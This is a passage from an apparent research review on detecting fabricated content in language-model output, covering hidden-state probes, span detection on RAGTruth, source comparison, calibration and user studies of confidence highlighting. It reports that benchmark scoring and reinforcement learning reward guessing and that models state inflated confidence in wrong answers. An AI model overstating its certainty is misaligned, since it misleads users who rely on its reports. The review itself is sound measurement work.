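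They gave Llama-3-8B 12,293 short prompts of this kind. To sort the wrong answers, they stopped the model from using the subject's name when it predicted the answer, and measured how much its probabilities changed. They classed an error as a wrong association if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as a guess otherwise. This gave 1,406 wrong associations and 7,381 guesses. The table shows how well three signals distinguished each kind from correct answers.

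| Signal | AUC for guesses | AUC for wrong associations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views, shown in the last row, measure only how well known a subject is, yet they identify guesses about as well as the model's own probabilities and nearly as well as the probe. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether the result is true. They tested only short factual completions, so the result may differ for long answers.

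Some of the signal is there before the model answers. In the same experiment, a probe on the subject's name alone had an AUC of 0.91 for detecting guesses. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested probes on financial questions and found that reading the answer as well as the question raised the AUC by only 0.06 to 0.10. A score based on the question alone can't distinguish a right answer to that question from a wrong one. In a biography of an obscure person, a probe that relies on this signal would tend to flag the true details along with the false ones.

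Still, probes only partly overlap with the other confidence signals. In *Confidently Wrong*, the rank correlation between the probe's scores and the agreement among repeated answers was 0.28 to 0.48. The probe also did somewhat better than guessing on Cheang and colleagues' wrong associations, where the answer's probability was useless.

Obeso and colleagues found hints of a more general signal when they tested their entity probes on mathematics problems. The linear probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUC of 0.86 for detecting wrong solutions, compared with 0.69 for entropy, although the solutions contained no names or dates. However, each solution's score was the highest score of any token in it. Longer solutions have more chances of a high score and may also be wrong more often, so length could explain part of the result.

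Any such signal also depends on wording. Haller and colleagues altered true and false statements by adding typing errors, rearranging the words or translating them into French and Spanish. Even when they trained new probes on the altered statements, the AUC fell as the wording became more unusual, across all the model families they tested. With Llama 3.1 8B, it fell even for questions the model could answer correctly.

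## Finding where a fabricated span begins and ends

When Obeso and colleagues tested their entity probes, Claude had already marked the names, dates and citations to score. Software that checks a new answer gets only the tokens and has to work out where each fabrication starts and ends. Researchers usually study this problem with answers that a model writes from supplied documents, because annotators can check each phrase against the source.

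### Where annotators draw the boundaries

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of 17,790 texts that many later studies use. Six language models wrote the texts, which are answers to everyday questions based on retrieved passages, descriptions of restaurants and bars based on Yelp data, and news summaries. Two annotators marked the unsupported words in each text, and a third reviewed it if their markings differed considerably. A marked span either contradicts the source (a conflict) or adds something the source doesn't mention (baseless information), even if the addition is true.

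In one example, the source says that 3D ultrasound scans work best between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, and that the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The model recommended an appointment "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", and the annotators marked that whole phrase. Marking only the numbers would be just as reasonable. A detector that flagged "20 and 32" would send the reader to the right place, but it would cover only 9 of the 58 marked characters. Its F1 on this span would be 27% by the collection's official character-based measure.

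People disagree about boundaries too. The two annotators agreed on 91.8% of texts but only 78.8% of spans. Labelling whole sentences avoids the boundary problem but is still difficult. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), trained annotators were about 77% accurate individually and 89% when two agreed.

Fabrications also become rarer as the pieces of text being checked get smaller. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) counted 13,277 separate fabricated spans in the collection's 2.3 million words. The median span was five words long, and 9% were longer than 20. The table shows the precision of the hypothetical detector used earlier (70% recall, 10% false positive rate).

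| What the detector has to find | Share of all items | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Texts containing a fabrication | 43% | 84% |
| Fabricated words | 5.6% | 29% |
| First words of fabricated spans | 0.6% | 4% |

### The first token stands out

Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, tested whether a model's uncertainty lasts throughout a fabricated span. They recovered the probabilities that four open models had assigned at every token of the RAGTruth texts each had written. They then grouped the fabricated tokens by their position in the span and compared each group with the non-fabricated tokens.

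Entropy identified the first fabricated token with an AUC close to 0.8 in all four models. For later tokens, neither entropy nor any other measure based on the model's output scores did much better than chance (0.5). The median fabricated span was six to eight tokens long, so these measures give almost no information about most of a typical fabrication.

A model's uncertainty can drop before a fabricated span ends. Niu and colleagues mention texts that name a local police officer whom the source leaves unnamed. Suppose a model writes "Officer Bartholomew" and the name consists of the tokens "Bar", "th", "olom" and "ew". If 32 first tokens are equally likely after "Officer", the entropy is 5 bits. After "Barth", the model may give "olom" a probability of 0.95 and one alternative the other 0.05, which lowers the entropy to about 0.3 bits. The name is still invented, but the model is now only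 completing a familiar word. The same can happen in longer fabrications. In a baseless claim that a restaurant accepts credit cards, "cards" is almost certain once the model has written "credit".

A detector that relies on entropy might therefore highlight "Bar" and leave the rest of the name unmarked. It would also raise many false alarms, because the first token of a correct name is also hard to predict. With an AUC of 0.8, nearly 30 non-fabricated tokens in a 150-token answer would score higher than the first token of a typical fabricated span.

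Detection also varied widely around the average. When Snel and Oh computed the AUC separately for each answer, the first token was easy to detect in some and hard in others. They tested Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2, all from 2023 and already old when the study appeared, so newer models may show a different pattern.

### Labels for the beginning and the inside

Gupta and Buscaldi used hidden states to look for the start of a fabricated span and its continuation. They gave each token one of three labels: "begin" for the first fabricated token, "inside" for the rest of the span, and "outside" for text that isn't fabricated. In "Officer Bartholomew arrived", where the name is fabricated, "Bar" is "begin", the next three tokens are "inside", and the other words are "outside".

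Five classifiers were trained on hidden states from ten places in the network. The simplest labels each token separately. Another, a recurrent network, also uses the tokens before and after it. Adding a conditional random field (CRF) makes the classifier choose the best sequence of labels for the whole text, so it can't label a token "inside" without a "begin" before it. Another version adds an attention layer to connect distant tokens, and the largest replaces the recurrent network with BERT, an existing language model.

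The table shows how well they found the 265 onsets in SmolLM2's text. The counts follow from the published precision and recall.

| Classifier | Onsets found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each token separately | 103 | 220 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Recurrent network | 106 | 260 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Recurrent network and CRF | 64 | 88 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Recurrent network, attention and CRF | 80 | 110 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
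| BERT and CRF | 61 | 52 | 0.54 | 0.23 |

The CRF removes about two-thirds of the recurrent network's false alarms but also loses 40% of the onsets the network found. Reading the neighbouring tokens does not help by itself, probably because a hidden state already contains information about the earlier text.

Gupta and Buscaldi also tested text from TinyLlama and Mistral-7B. Across all three models, no classifier that used the writing model's own states had a precision above 0.54 or a recall above 0.40. The recall limit may not be firm. The researchers had chosen the layers where fabricated and sound tokens differed most on average, but when they tried a random set of layers on SmolLM2, the two classifiers without a CRF found 56% and 59% of the onsets, with slightly better precision.

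These results seem to conflict with Snel and Oh's finding that onsets are easier to detect than the rest of a fabricated span, and with the AUC of about 0.90 that Gupta and Buscaldi report for SmolLM2. The main reason is that onsets are rare, making up only 2.4% of the tokens from SmolLM2, 2.2% from TinyLlama and 0.5% from Mistral. The task is also harder, because Snel and Oh compared onsets only with sound tokens, whereas these classifiers must also distinguish them from "inside" tokens, which are 11 times as common as onsets in SmolLM2's text.

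Rarity is much less of a problem for the "inside" tokens. The simplest classifier's AUC was only 0.72, but its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.46, compared with 0.33 for onsets. That AUC is also well above entropy's for later tokens, although the texts were different. Hidden states seem to keep some trace of a fabrication after the probabilities have returned to normal.

### A second model as the observer

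Gupta and Buscaldi then passed SmolLM2's text through other models and trained the same classifiers on those models' hidden states. With Gemma 2, a model of similar size, the simplest classifier found 57% of the onsets at a precision of 0.42, both higher than with SmolLM2's own states. The BERT classifier reached a precision of 0.63 with Gemma 2 but found only 28% of the onsets.

All the observers in this test were more capable than SmolLM2, which could explain their advantage. The researchers therefore used SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters) to check text from the larger Mistral (7 billion). With the attention and CRF classifier, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.242 for SmolLM2's states and 0.221 for Mistral's own. With the simplest classifier, Mistral's own states did better, at 0.172 against 0.130.

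The test set had only 57 onsets, and the researchers trained each classifier once, so these differences could be due to chance. The result still suggests that a small model can roughly match self-detection. This agrees with Obeso and colleagues' finding that probes work on other models' text.

### Carrying evidence along the span

If only the first token of a fabricated span gives a strong signal, a detector can try to use that signal when judging the words that follow. Itkin found that in RAGTruth, a word is fabricated 90.2% of the time when the previous word is fabricated, and 0.6% of the time when the previous word is sound. Suppose the evidence at some word is only twice as likely for a fabricated word as for a sound one. The chance that this word is fabricated is then about 1% if the previous word was sound and about 95% if it was fabricated.

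Itkin's detector learns such patterns from 33 measurements for each word. Twenty describe the text, such as whether the word appears in the source. Seven come from an entailment model that estimates whether the source supports or contradicts the sentence. The other six come from TinyLlama and include the word's log-probability and the entropy. A small recurrent network processes the measurements in both directions and scores every word.

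On RAGTruth, the recurrent network had an AUC of 0.840, compared with 0.730 for a linear classifier that scored each word separately. Itkin ran two further tests to find the source of the gain. A larger classifier that still scored words separately reached 0.765. The recurrent network reached 0.791 when Itkin shuffled the words in training and testing, so nearly half of its improvement over the linear classifier depends on word order.

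The detector is less accurate at flagging individual words than its AUC suggests. At a threshold of 0.5, it found about 65% of the fabricated words, but only 16% of the words it flagged were fabricated. Its span F1 was 0.394, compared with a published 0.589 on the same collection for LettuceDetect, a much larger model trained to compare an answer with its source.

Because the network carries evidence along the span, the start is also harder to locate. On average, its score was already 0.45 just before a fabrication and rose gradually to 0.65 by the twentieth word. Itkin counted a start as found if the detector placed it within three words of the true position. The network found 30% of starts with a precision of 17%, while the linear classifier found 52% with a precision of 10%. A version of the network that read only forwards, as a detector must while the model is still writing, had an AUC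 of 0.802.

### Reading the answer with and without its documents

Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, look for the effect of the documents on each token. An open model reads the finished answer twice, once after the question and the documents and once after the question alone. The detector subtracts one hidden state from the other:

change at token i = state with documents − state without documents

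The documents should affect a supported token more strongly, or more consistently, than an invented one. However, an answer may take a fact from the documents and build on it several sentences later. The documents may then have little direct effect on the later tokens, even though those tokens are sound. The detector therefore also calculates how much of the change at a token goes beyond what it could have picked up from earlier tokens in the answer:

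residual at token i = change at i − Σ over earlier tokens j [attention from i to j × change at j]

A small classifier turns the change and the residual into a score. The last step smooths the scores with the forward-backward algorithm, which speech researchers used on lattices. This step assumes each token has a 99.3% chance of having the same label as the previous one. If three neighbouring tokens score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, smoothing raises the middle score to 0.97.

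The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B reading RAGTruth's question-answering texts. The probe in the second and third rows uses Azaria and Mitchell's method.

| Token score | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Probe on hidden states with documents | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| The same probe, smoothed | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Change in hidden states | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Change and residual | 0.92 | 0.53 |
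| Change and residual, smoothed (CORTEX) | 0.94 | 0.59 |

The log-probability did slightly worse than guessing, probably because most fabricated tokens come after the onset and Qwen hadn't written the text. CORTEX did far better, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94 across three reading models. But much of its lead over the older probe comes from smoothing, which any token detector can use. When both methods were smoothed, comparing the two readings added about eight points of average precision.

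Smoothing can make span boundaries less accurate. Furumai and colleagues show an example in which it merged several separate fabrications into one long span, including the correct words between them. They report token-level AUC and average precision, which don't directly measure whether a flag starts and ends in the right place.

Itkin, by contrast, concluded that hidden states don't reliably encode fabrication, because linear probes on the writing model's own states had AUCs of only 0.54 to 0.57 on RAGTruth. Furumai and colleagues used only the question-answering texts, which were the easiest for Itkin's main detector, but that hardly explains a gap of 0.3 in AUC. Gupta and Buscaldi's simplest classifier found 42% of the "inside" tokens in Mistral's answers with a precision of 0.49, although these tokens made up only 5% of the text. Itkin's weak results are therefore probably due more to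 how the probes were built than to what hidden states contain.

### Comparing each word with the source

CORTEX, Itkin's detector and LettuceDetect all use the source document, so they don't rely only on the writing model's confidence. But they may also flag true statements. In one of Furumai and colleagues' examples, CORTEX gave high scores to sensible advice that the supplied passages didn't contain. A company whose chatbot must answer only from approved documents might want such advice flagged, but a user looking for general help might not.

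In *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, Yamada and Arase (2026) test whether the source makes each word of an answer predictable. Their model hides one token of the answer at a time and looks for the source token whose vector best matches the gap. If the best match is poor, the model flags the hidden token. It can also show the reader which part of the source it matched. In a manual check of 588 words that were not fabricated, the best match was the exact evidence or in a relevant sentence 77% of the time.

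The table compares three detectors on the same RAGTruth test texts.

| Detector | Questions: precision | Questions: recall | Summaries: precision | Summaries: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 67% | 62% | 60% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to list the spans | 45% | 36% | 64% | 38% |
| Yamada and Arase | 41% | 83% | 43% | 38% |

Yamada and Arase's high recall on questions depends on the kind of fabrication. Across both tasks, their detector caught 76% of obvious baseless information and 83% of subtle baseless information, but only 16% of obvious conflicts and 18% of subtle ones. The detector can miss a conflict because the conflicting text usually has a close match in the source. In one summary, a pharmacists' association "urged" laws that, according to the source, it opposed. The detector matched "urged" to "oppose" with high confidence and accepted it. Most of the fabricated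 text in the question-answering set was baseless, which favours this method.

Developers already use source comparison in live systems. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* describes HaluGate, which checks answers against the results of a database lookup or document search. If a lookup returns 1887 to 1889 as the Eiffel Tower's construction dates and the model writes "1950", a token classifier flags the date. A second model then labels the flagged span as contradicted, unsupported or supported, and the system drops the flag if the span is supported.

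HaluGate's developers report that the token classifier alone has an F1 of 59%, missing nearly half of the fabrications, and that a third of its flags are wrong. The second model can remove false alarms but can't recover missed fabrications. The full check typically adds 76 milliseconds, which is short compared with the time a model takes to write an answer. Without a lookup result, HaluGate can only mark a factual answer as unverified.

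### Training on labels from other models

A mathematical solution has no source document, and its errors are often wrong steps instead of invented facts. Min and colleagues trained a detector for such errors on labels from four language models. Each model read a solution several times and copied out the fragments it considered wrong. The copies often differed slightly from the original, with only 64% matching exactly. Another model corrected the copies, which raised the share to 98%. The researchers then combined the labels, giving more weight to models whose labels better matched a small trusted set.

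The resulting detector reads only the problem and the solution, so its scores don't measure the confidence of the model that wrote the solution. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 supplied the test labels. On four sets of mathematics problems, the largest version (8 billion parameters) had a token F1 of 64% to 69% on solutions with errors. GPT-4.1, which had supplied some of the training labels, scored 47% to 56%.

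The F1 score excludes solutions without errors, where every flag is a false alarm. The largest version flagged 1% to 4% of the tokens in those solutions, and the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 5% to 11%. In a long solution, even 1% can mean several false alarms.

The detector's performance also depends on its training data. When the researchers trained it only on mathematics by GPT-4o-mini, its F1 on that model's computer code was between 41% and 49%. Adding code to the training data raised this to between 70% and 74%. On mathematics by Gemini 2.0 Flash, the original detector scored 41%, and adding Gemini's solutions to the training data raised the score by only one point.

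## Fabrications that models produce with high confidence

Models produce some fabrications with high confidence, such as the stock phrases that Whisper outputs when transcribing noise and the wrong answers that a chatbot repeats in every sample. The more common these are, the smaller the share of all fabrications that any confidence flag can catch.

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors on questions that a model had already answered correctly. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, repeated the search with more prompts. They sorted errors by whether the model reliably produces the right answer when asked directly, and whether it gives the wrong one with high certainty.

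| | Certain of the wrong answer | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the right answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Doesn't know it | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Confidence signals can catch only the errors in the right-hand column. Both papers focus on certainty misalignment, where lack of knowledge can't explain the mistake. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* leaves for future work the confident errors that a model makes on questions it can't answer.

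### Errors on questions the model can answer

The researchers tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on about 24,000 trivia questions and 23,000 questions that people had typed into Google. Each model answered every question six times, once by always choosing the most probable token and five times with some randomness. The researchers counted an answer as known if all six attempts matched the reference, which happened for about two-thirds of the trivia questions and one-third of the Google questions. In most other cases, all six were wrong.

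They then put a different introduction before the questions each model knew. Some introductions asked for accurate answers, and others imitated a hesitant user. One, written with deliberate spelling mistakes, described two students, Alice and Bob, who needed only 50% to pass a test. With these introductions, the models got 3% to 14% of the known questions wrong. Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate" it answered "Arctic fox". The introductions may not explain every change, because the knowledge test included three solved examples and the new prompts only one.

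The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold t that gave the lowest total of

(wrong answers with certainty above t) + (right answers with certainty below t)

The researchers used equal numbers of right and wrong answers for this step. In natural proportions, wrong answers are so rare that the best threshold for certainty is lower, so more errors count as certain. Using equal numbers therefore gives a more cautious estimate of how common confident errors are.

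Between 9% and 43% of the errors on questions the model knew were above the confidence threshold, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. This range includes the three models and their instruction-tuned versions, which were trained further to follow requests. For every 1,000 trivia questions that Mistral knew, ordinary-sounding prompts produced about 49 errors, of which about 9 had a high first-token probability. For the Google questions, the figures were about 92 and 36. A flag set at these thresholds would catch 57% to 91% of such errors.

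Confident errors also tend to recur when the prompt changes. On the Google questions, 41% of Mistral's confident errors overlapped between pairs of prompt styles, compared with 14% for randomly chosen sets of its errors. So rewording a question and checking whether the answer changes will miss some confident errors. A second model may be more useful, because two models shared only 9% to 16% of their errors on questions that both knew.

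Simhi and colleagues also tested ways to stop these errors. Methods based on certainty worked well on errors in general but much worse on confident ones, while probes on hidden states did only slightly worse on confident errors. Training a probe on errors of which 65% were confident improved on existing methods by 1% to 5%, so most of the problem remained.

### Why training produces errors

Kalai and colleagues argue that errors would arise even if every sentence in the training text were true. A new model learns from this text in a stage called pretraining, and the result is called a base model. To show why it makes errors, they turn it into a classifier. The classifier receives a mixture of true statements and random plausible errors, half of each, and calls a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. If the model can't separate the two groups, it gives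 too much probability to some errors and will sometimes write them. In simplified form, the result is

error rate ≥ 2 × (share misclassified) − (valid answers / possible errors) − δ

A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is only about 0.005. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and how often they occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small because, when that total is too high or too low, adjusting it would reduce the training loss.

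Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text gives an estimate of how many are missing from it. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the theory predicts that a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

A base model that never made errors would therefore have to be badly calibrated, like one that always answers "I don't know". But a calibrated model's errors can be easy to flag. If it has no information about someone's birthday, it should give each of the 365 dates a probability of about 0.3%, so almost any confidence threshold would flag whichever date it wrote.

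A perfectly calibrated model would still make some confident errors, because 50 of every 1,000 answers it gave with 95% confidence would be wrong. It would also repeat falsehoods that are common in its training text.

### How later training removes the doubt

After pretraining, developers train models further to follow instructions and give better answers. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers. Simhi and colleagues found a similar change in Mistral. About 20% of the base model's errors on known questions had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned model's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

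Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the remaining guessing to how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

This scoring can also reward overconfidence. Suppose answers A, B and C have chances of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 of being right. A calibrated model that picks each answer with that probability scores 0.34 on average (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²), but a model that always picks A scores 0.4. Training to maximize the score therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, although A is right only 40% of the time. Ten sampled answers would then all be A, and their semantic entropy would be 0.

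Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would lose one point on average by answering, while one with a 95% chance would gain half a point.

Developers rarely publish the figures needed to see whether calibration is improving. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed nine reports on recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration.

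### When repeated answers agree

In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) asked four small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters) 150 questions each and scored every answer by the agreement among five further samples. Of the eighth of answers with the most agreement, 36% were fabricated, compared with 73% of the eighth with the least.

Agreement is clearly informative, but much of the difference in fabrication rates comes from the subject matter. The models got 2.5% of grade-school science questions wrong, 74% of the Google questions, and 93% of a set written to exploit common misconceptions. Ranking answers only by which set the question came from would give an AUC of about 0.91, compared with 0.64 for the agreement score.

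Semantic entropy was slightly higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. Cherif attributes this to the small models converging on common misconceptions but wording their correct answers in varied ways.

### Confidence stated in words

Customers who can't get token probabilities can still ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compared these percentages on 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. The models had to choose between the two names without searching the web. In one question, the description fits both Edward Witten and Albert Einstein, except that the person never won the Nobel Prize in Physics, which rules out Einstein.

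| Model and setting | Wrong answers | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, less reasoning | 23.9% | 72 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, more reasoning | 6.2% | 88 | 74 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 85 | 85 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 93 | 86 |
| GPT-5.2, less reasoning | 11.8% | 91 | 84 |
| GPT-5.2, more reasoning | 10.3% | 91 | 81 |

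Without reasoning, DeepSeek's stated confidence was useless for finding its errors. In the other cases, average confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but confidence levels were not comparable across models. GPT-5.2 was more confident in its wrong answers than Claude was in its right answers when Claude used less reasoning. More reasoning reduced Claude's errors by about three-quarters but made it more confident in those that remained.

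Many of these errors weren't due to missing facts. Hu and colleagues separately asked Claude a yes/no question about the decisive fact for each scientist, such as whether Einstein won the prize. In 61% of the cases where Claude chose the wrong scientist with less reasoning, it answered both questions correctly. Some of those answers may have been lucky, since guessing gets both right a quarter of the time.

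Errors like these are also hard to find with other confidence signals. When Llama-3.1-8B answered the same questions, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.53. A fact checker that compared the scientists' full profiles reached 0.99.

Smaller models often state high confidence whatever they answer. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found that four families of open models were more confident in fabrications than in correct answers, with AUCs of 0.28 to 0.36. Reversing the scores would be risky, because the small models in Cherif's tests tended to rate their correct answers higher than their wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.69.

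A model's confidence rating also depends on how the prompt presents the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence in each of four options when only one could be right, so the ratings should have added up to 100%. They totaled 198% to 315% when the prompt presented each option as the model's own answer, and 135% to 243% when it presented each option as the user's.

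### Newer models

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six newer models 41 finance questions to answer from a folder of documents. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of at least 90 for every answer and averaged 98.5, but only 83% of its answers were right. Claude Fable 5 was right 95% of the time when its confidence was at least 90, and 65% of the time when it was between 80 and 89.

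With irrelevant documents added, 72% of the six models' wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80. However, the automatic grader had marked some right answers wrong because of their format, such as a date written differently. A provisional correction of the grading lowered the share to about 50%. Confident errors remained common, but 41 questions are too few to give a reliable rate.

A model can be well calibrated on one task and overconfident on another. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write* (2026) tested whether models could tell an author's age. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was 64% and its accuracy was 63%. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, with an average confidence of 67% and an accuracy of 94%. DeepSeek V4 was overconfident, with an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 23%.

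A model's overconfidence can depend more on the subject matter than on which model it is. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating* (2026) asked four models to recommend items from a catalogue. All four were underconfident about films, where they rarely invented anything, and overconfident about toys, where about half of their recommendations weren't in the catalogue. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, the dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence among specialised judging models, while the choice of model accounted for 15%.

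The newest models do better in some tests. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) asked models to name the author of a text, a task on which even GPT-6.1 Sol was right only 11% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% of all its answers, compared with 1.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. These are shares of all answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, gave most of its answers a confidence below 25%, so the low figures don't mean that high confidence was reliable.

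### How much a partial signal helps

A defender of confidence flags can accept all of this and reply that a flag doesn't need to catch every fabrication, only to make the unflagged text more reliable. If p is the share of answers that are wrong before flagging, then

error rate of unflagged answers = p × (1 − recall) / [p × (1 − recall) + (1 − p) × (1 − false positive rate)]

The result is below p whenever recall exceeds the false positive rate, so even a weak signal helps a little. The table shows how much the signal would have helped in three of the studies, calculated from their published figures. The finance results are for the folder with irrelevant documents.

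| Answers | What the flag marks | Wrong before flagging | Wrong among unflagged | Errors missed | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, finance | Confidence below 90 | 19% | 11% | 39% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, finance | Confidence below 90 | 21% | 19% | 85% | 1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, authorship | Confidence below 25 | 89% | 48% | 9% | 23% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, authorship | Confidence below 25 | 95% | 93% | 70% | 1% |
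| Small models, HalluScan | Least consistent eighth | 57% | 54% | 84% | 8% |
| Small models, HalluScan | All but the most consistent eighth | 57% | 36% | 8% | 82% |

The reply is most convincing for Claude Fable 5, whose flag cuts the error rate by more than 40%, with 14 of its 37 warnings correct. GPT-6.1 Sol's flag also catches most of the errors, but the task is so hard that nearly half of the unflagged answers are still wrong. In HalluScan, the error rate falls substantially only if the flag marks seven-eighths of the answers, including most of the correct ones.

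The results from Simhi and colleagues are more favourable to the reply. Of the trivia questions Mistral knew the answers to, it got about 5% wrong, and about 18% of those errors came with high certainty. Even if the flag also marked 30% of the right answers, only 1.3% of the unflagged answers would be wrong. On the Google questions, the error rate would fall from about 9% to 5%. But these figures cover only questions the model can answer, so they leave out the obscure names and dates it is most likely to invent.

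Changing the threshold is unlikely to help much for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model stated a confidence of at least 90 for 22 of its 26 wrong answers and 96 of its 97 right answers. The average confidence across these 118 answers was 98.4, which leaves little room to separate right from wrong.

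## What happens when people are shown the flags

The previous section's error rates for unflagged text are useful only if readers check the flagged text and read the rest as carefully as before. Since the early 2000s, researchers have tested how people respond to confidence highlighting, and the results are mostly disappointing.

### Early trials with dictation and voicemail

Endo, Ward and Terada proposed an editor for dictated text that highlighted suspect words and let the user jump to the next one (*Can confidence scores help users post-editing speech recognizer output?*, 2002). Their simple experiments suggested these functions could be valuable.

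Burke, Amento and Isenhour (2006) shaded voicemail transcripts by confidence and had people correct them by typing or by choosing from a menu. With the menu, people played less of the audio and concentrated on the important words. The researchers didn't compare shaded with unshaded text, so the study doesn't show whether shading helped.

Vertanen and Kristensson (2008), in *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition*, compared how people found errors with and without confidence underlining. Sixteen people each dictated 20 short paragraphs under each condition, then clicked on every error they could find. The software corrected each error when they clicked on it, so the researchers could time the search for errors separately from the typing.

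The confidence scores came from a confusion network, the chain of alternative words described earlier. Words with lower confidence had a deeper red underline, and above 0.9 the line was almost invisible. The network also gives a probability that a word is missing, so the display could underline a blank space where the recogniser might have missed a word. About 8.5% of the words were wrong.

| Errors | Found without underlining | Found with underlining |
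|---|---|---|
| All errors | 81% | 84% |
| Confidence of 0.9 or less (visibly underlined) | 81% | 92% |
| Confidence above 0.9 (not visibly underlined) | 82% | 71% |

People found more of the errors that were underlined but seem to have found fewer of those that weren't. The gain was statistically significant, while the loss was just as large but not significant (p = 0.085). Overall, underlining did not significantly change the number of errors found or the time taken per paragraph (9.7 seconds with underlining and 9.0 without).

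If both effects are real, readers are 11 percentage points more likely to find an error that is underlined and 11 points less likely to find one that isn't. Underlining therefore helps overall only when it covers more than about half of the errors. Judging by the percentages in the table, it covered about 60% here, which explains the small overall gain.

### Captions for deaf readers

People reading live captions can't stop to correct them, but they might want to know which words to doubt. For *Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Perspectives on Imperfect Automatic Speech Recognition* (2017), Berke, Caulfield and Huenerfauth showed 107 deaf and hard-of-hearing people videos of simulated business meetings, with captions that had a word error rate of 23.2%. One version of the captions put uncertain words in italics, one underlined them, one put them in bold yellow, and one left them unmarked.

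Participants liked the idea of confidence markings before they used them. Afterwards, 86.4% ranked the plain captions first. Their most common complaint was distraction, since they had to watch the speaker as well as read. They also thought the marked captions were less accurate, although the error rates were the same. But some said the markings made them more aware of errors.

The study measured preferences, while Shiver and Wolfe (2015) tested comprehension in *Evaluating Alternatives for Better Deaf Accessibility to Selected Web-Based Multimedia*. They found that colouring uncertain words neither helped nor harmed viewers' understanding.

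Viewers may accept markings that show something other than confidence. In interviews and prototype tests by Kafle, Yeung and Huenerfauth (2019), deaf and hard-of-hearing people favoured underlining 5% to 15% of caption words to show which were important. Confidence markings instead draw attention to words that may be wrong.

### Nine recognisers and 36 editors

The dictation and caption studies both used speech recognisers that are now old. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) repeated the test with newer ones. It first measured how well the confidence scores find errors, then showed the scores to people.

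They ran 90 three-minute English recordings through nine recognisers and aligned the 810 transcripts with correct ones, which gave 394,348 word pairs. For each transcript, they chose the confidence threshold with the highest F1 score. The table gives the averages.

| Recogniser | Word error rate | Best threshold | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% | 0.92 | 52% | 56% | 0.87 |
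| AssemblyAI | 6% | 0.55 | 46% | 36% | 0.78 |
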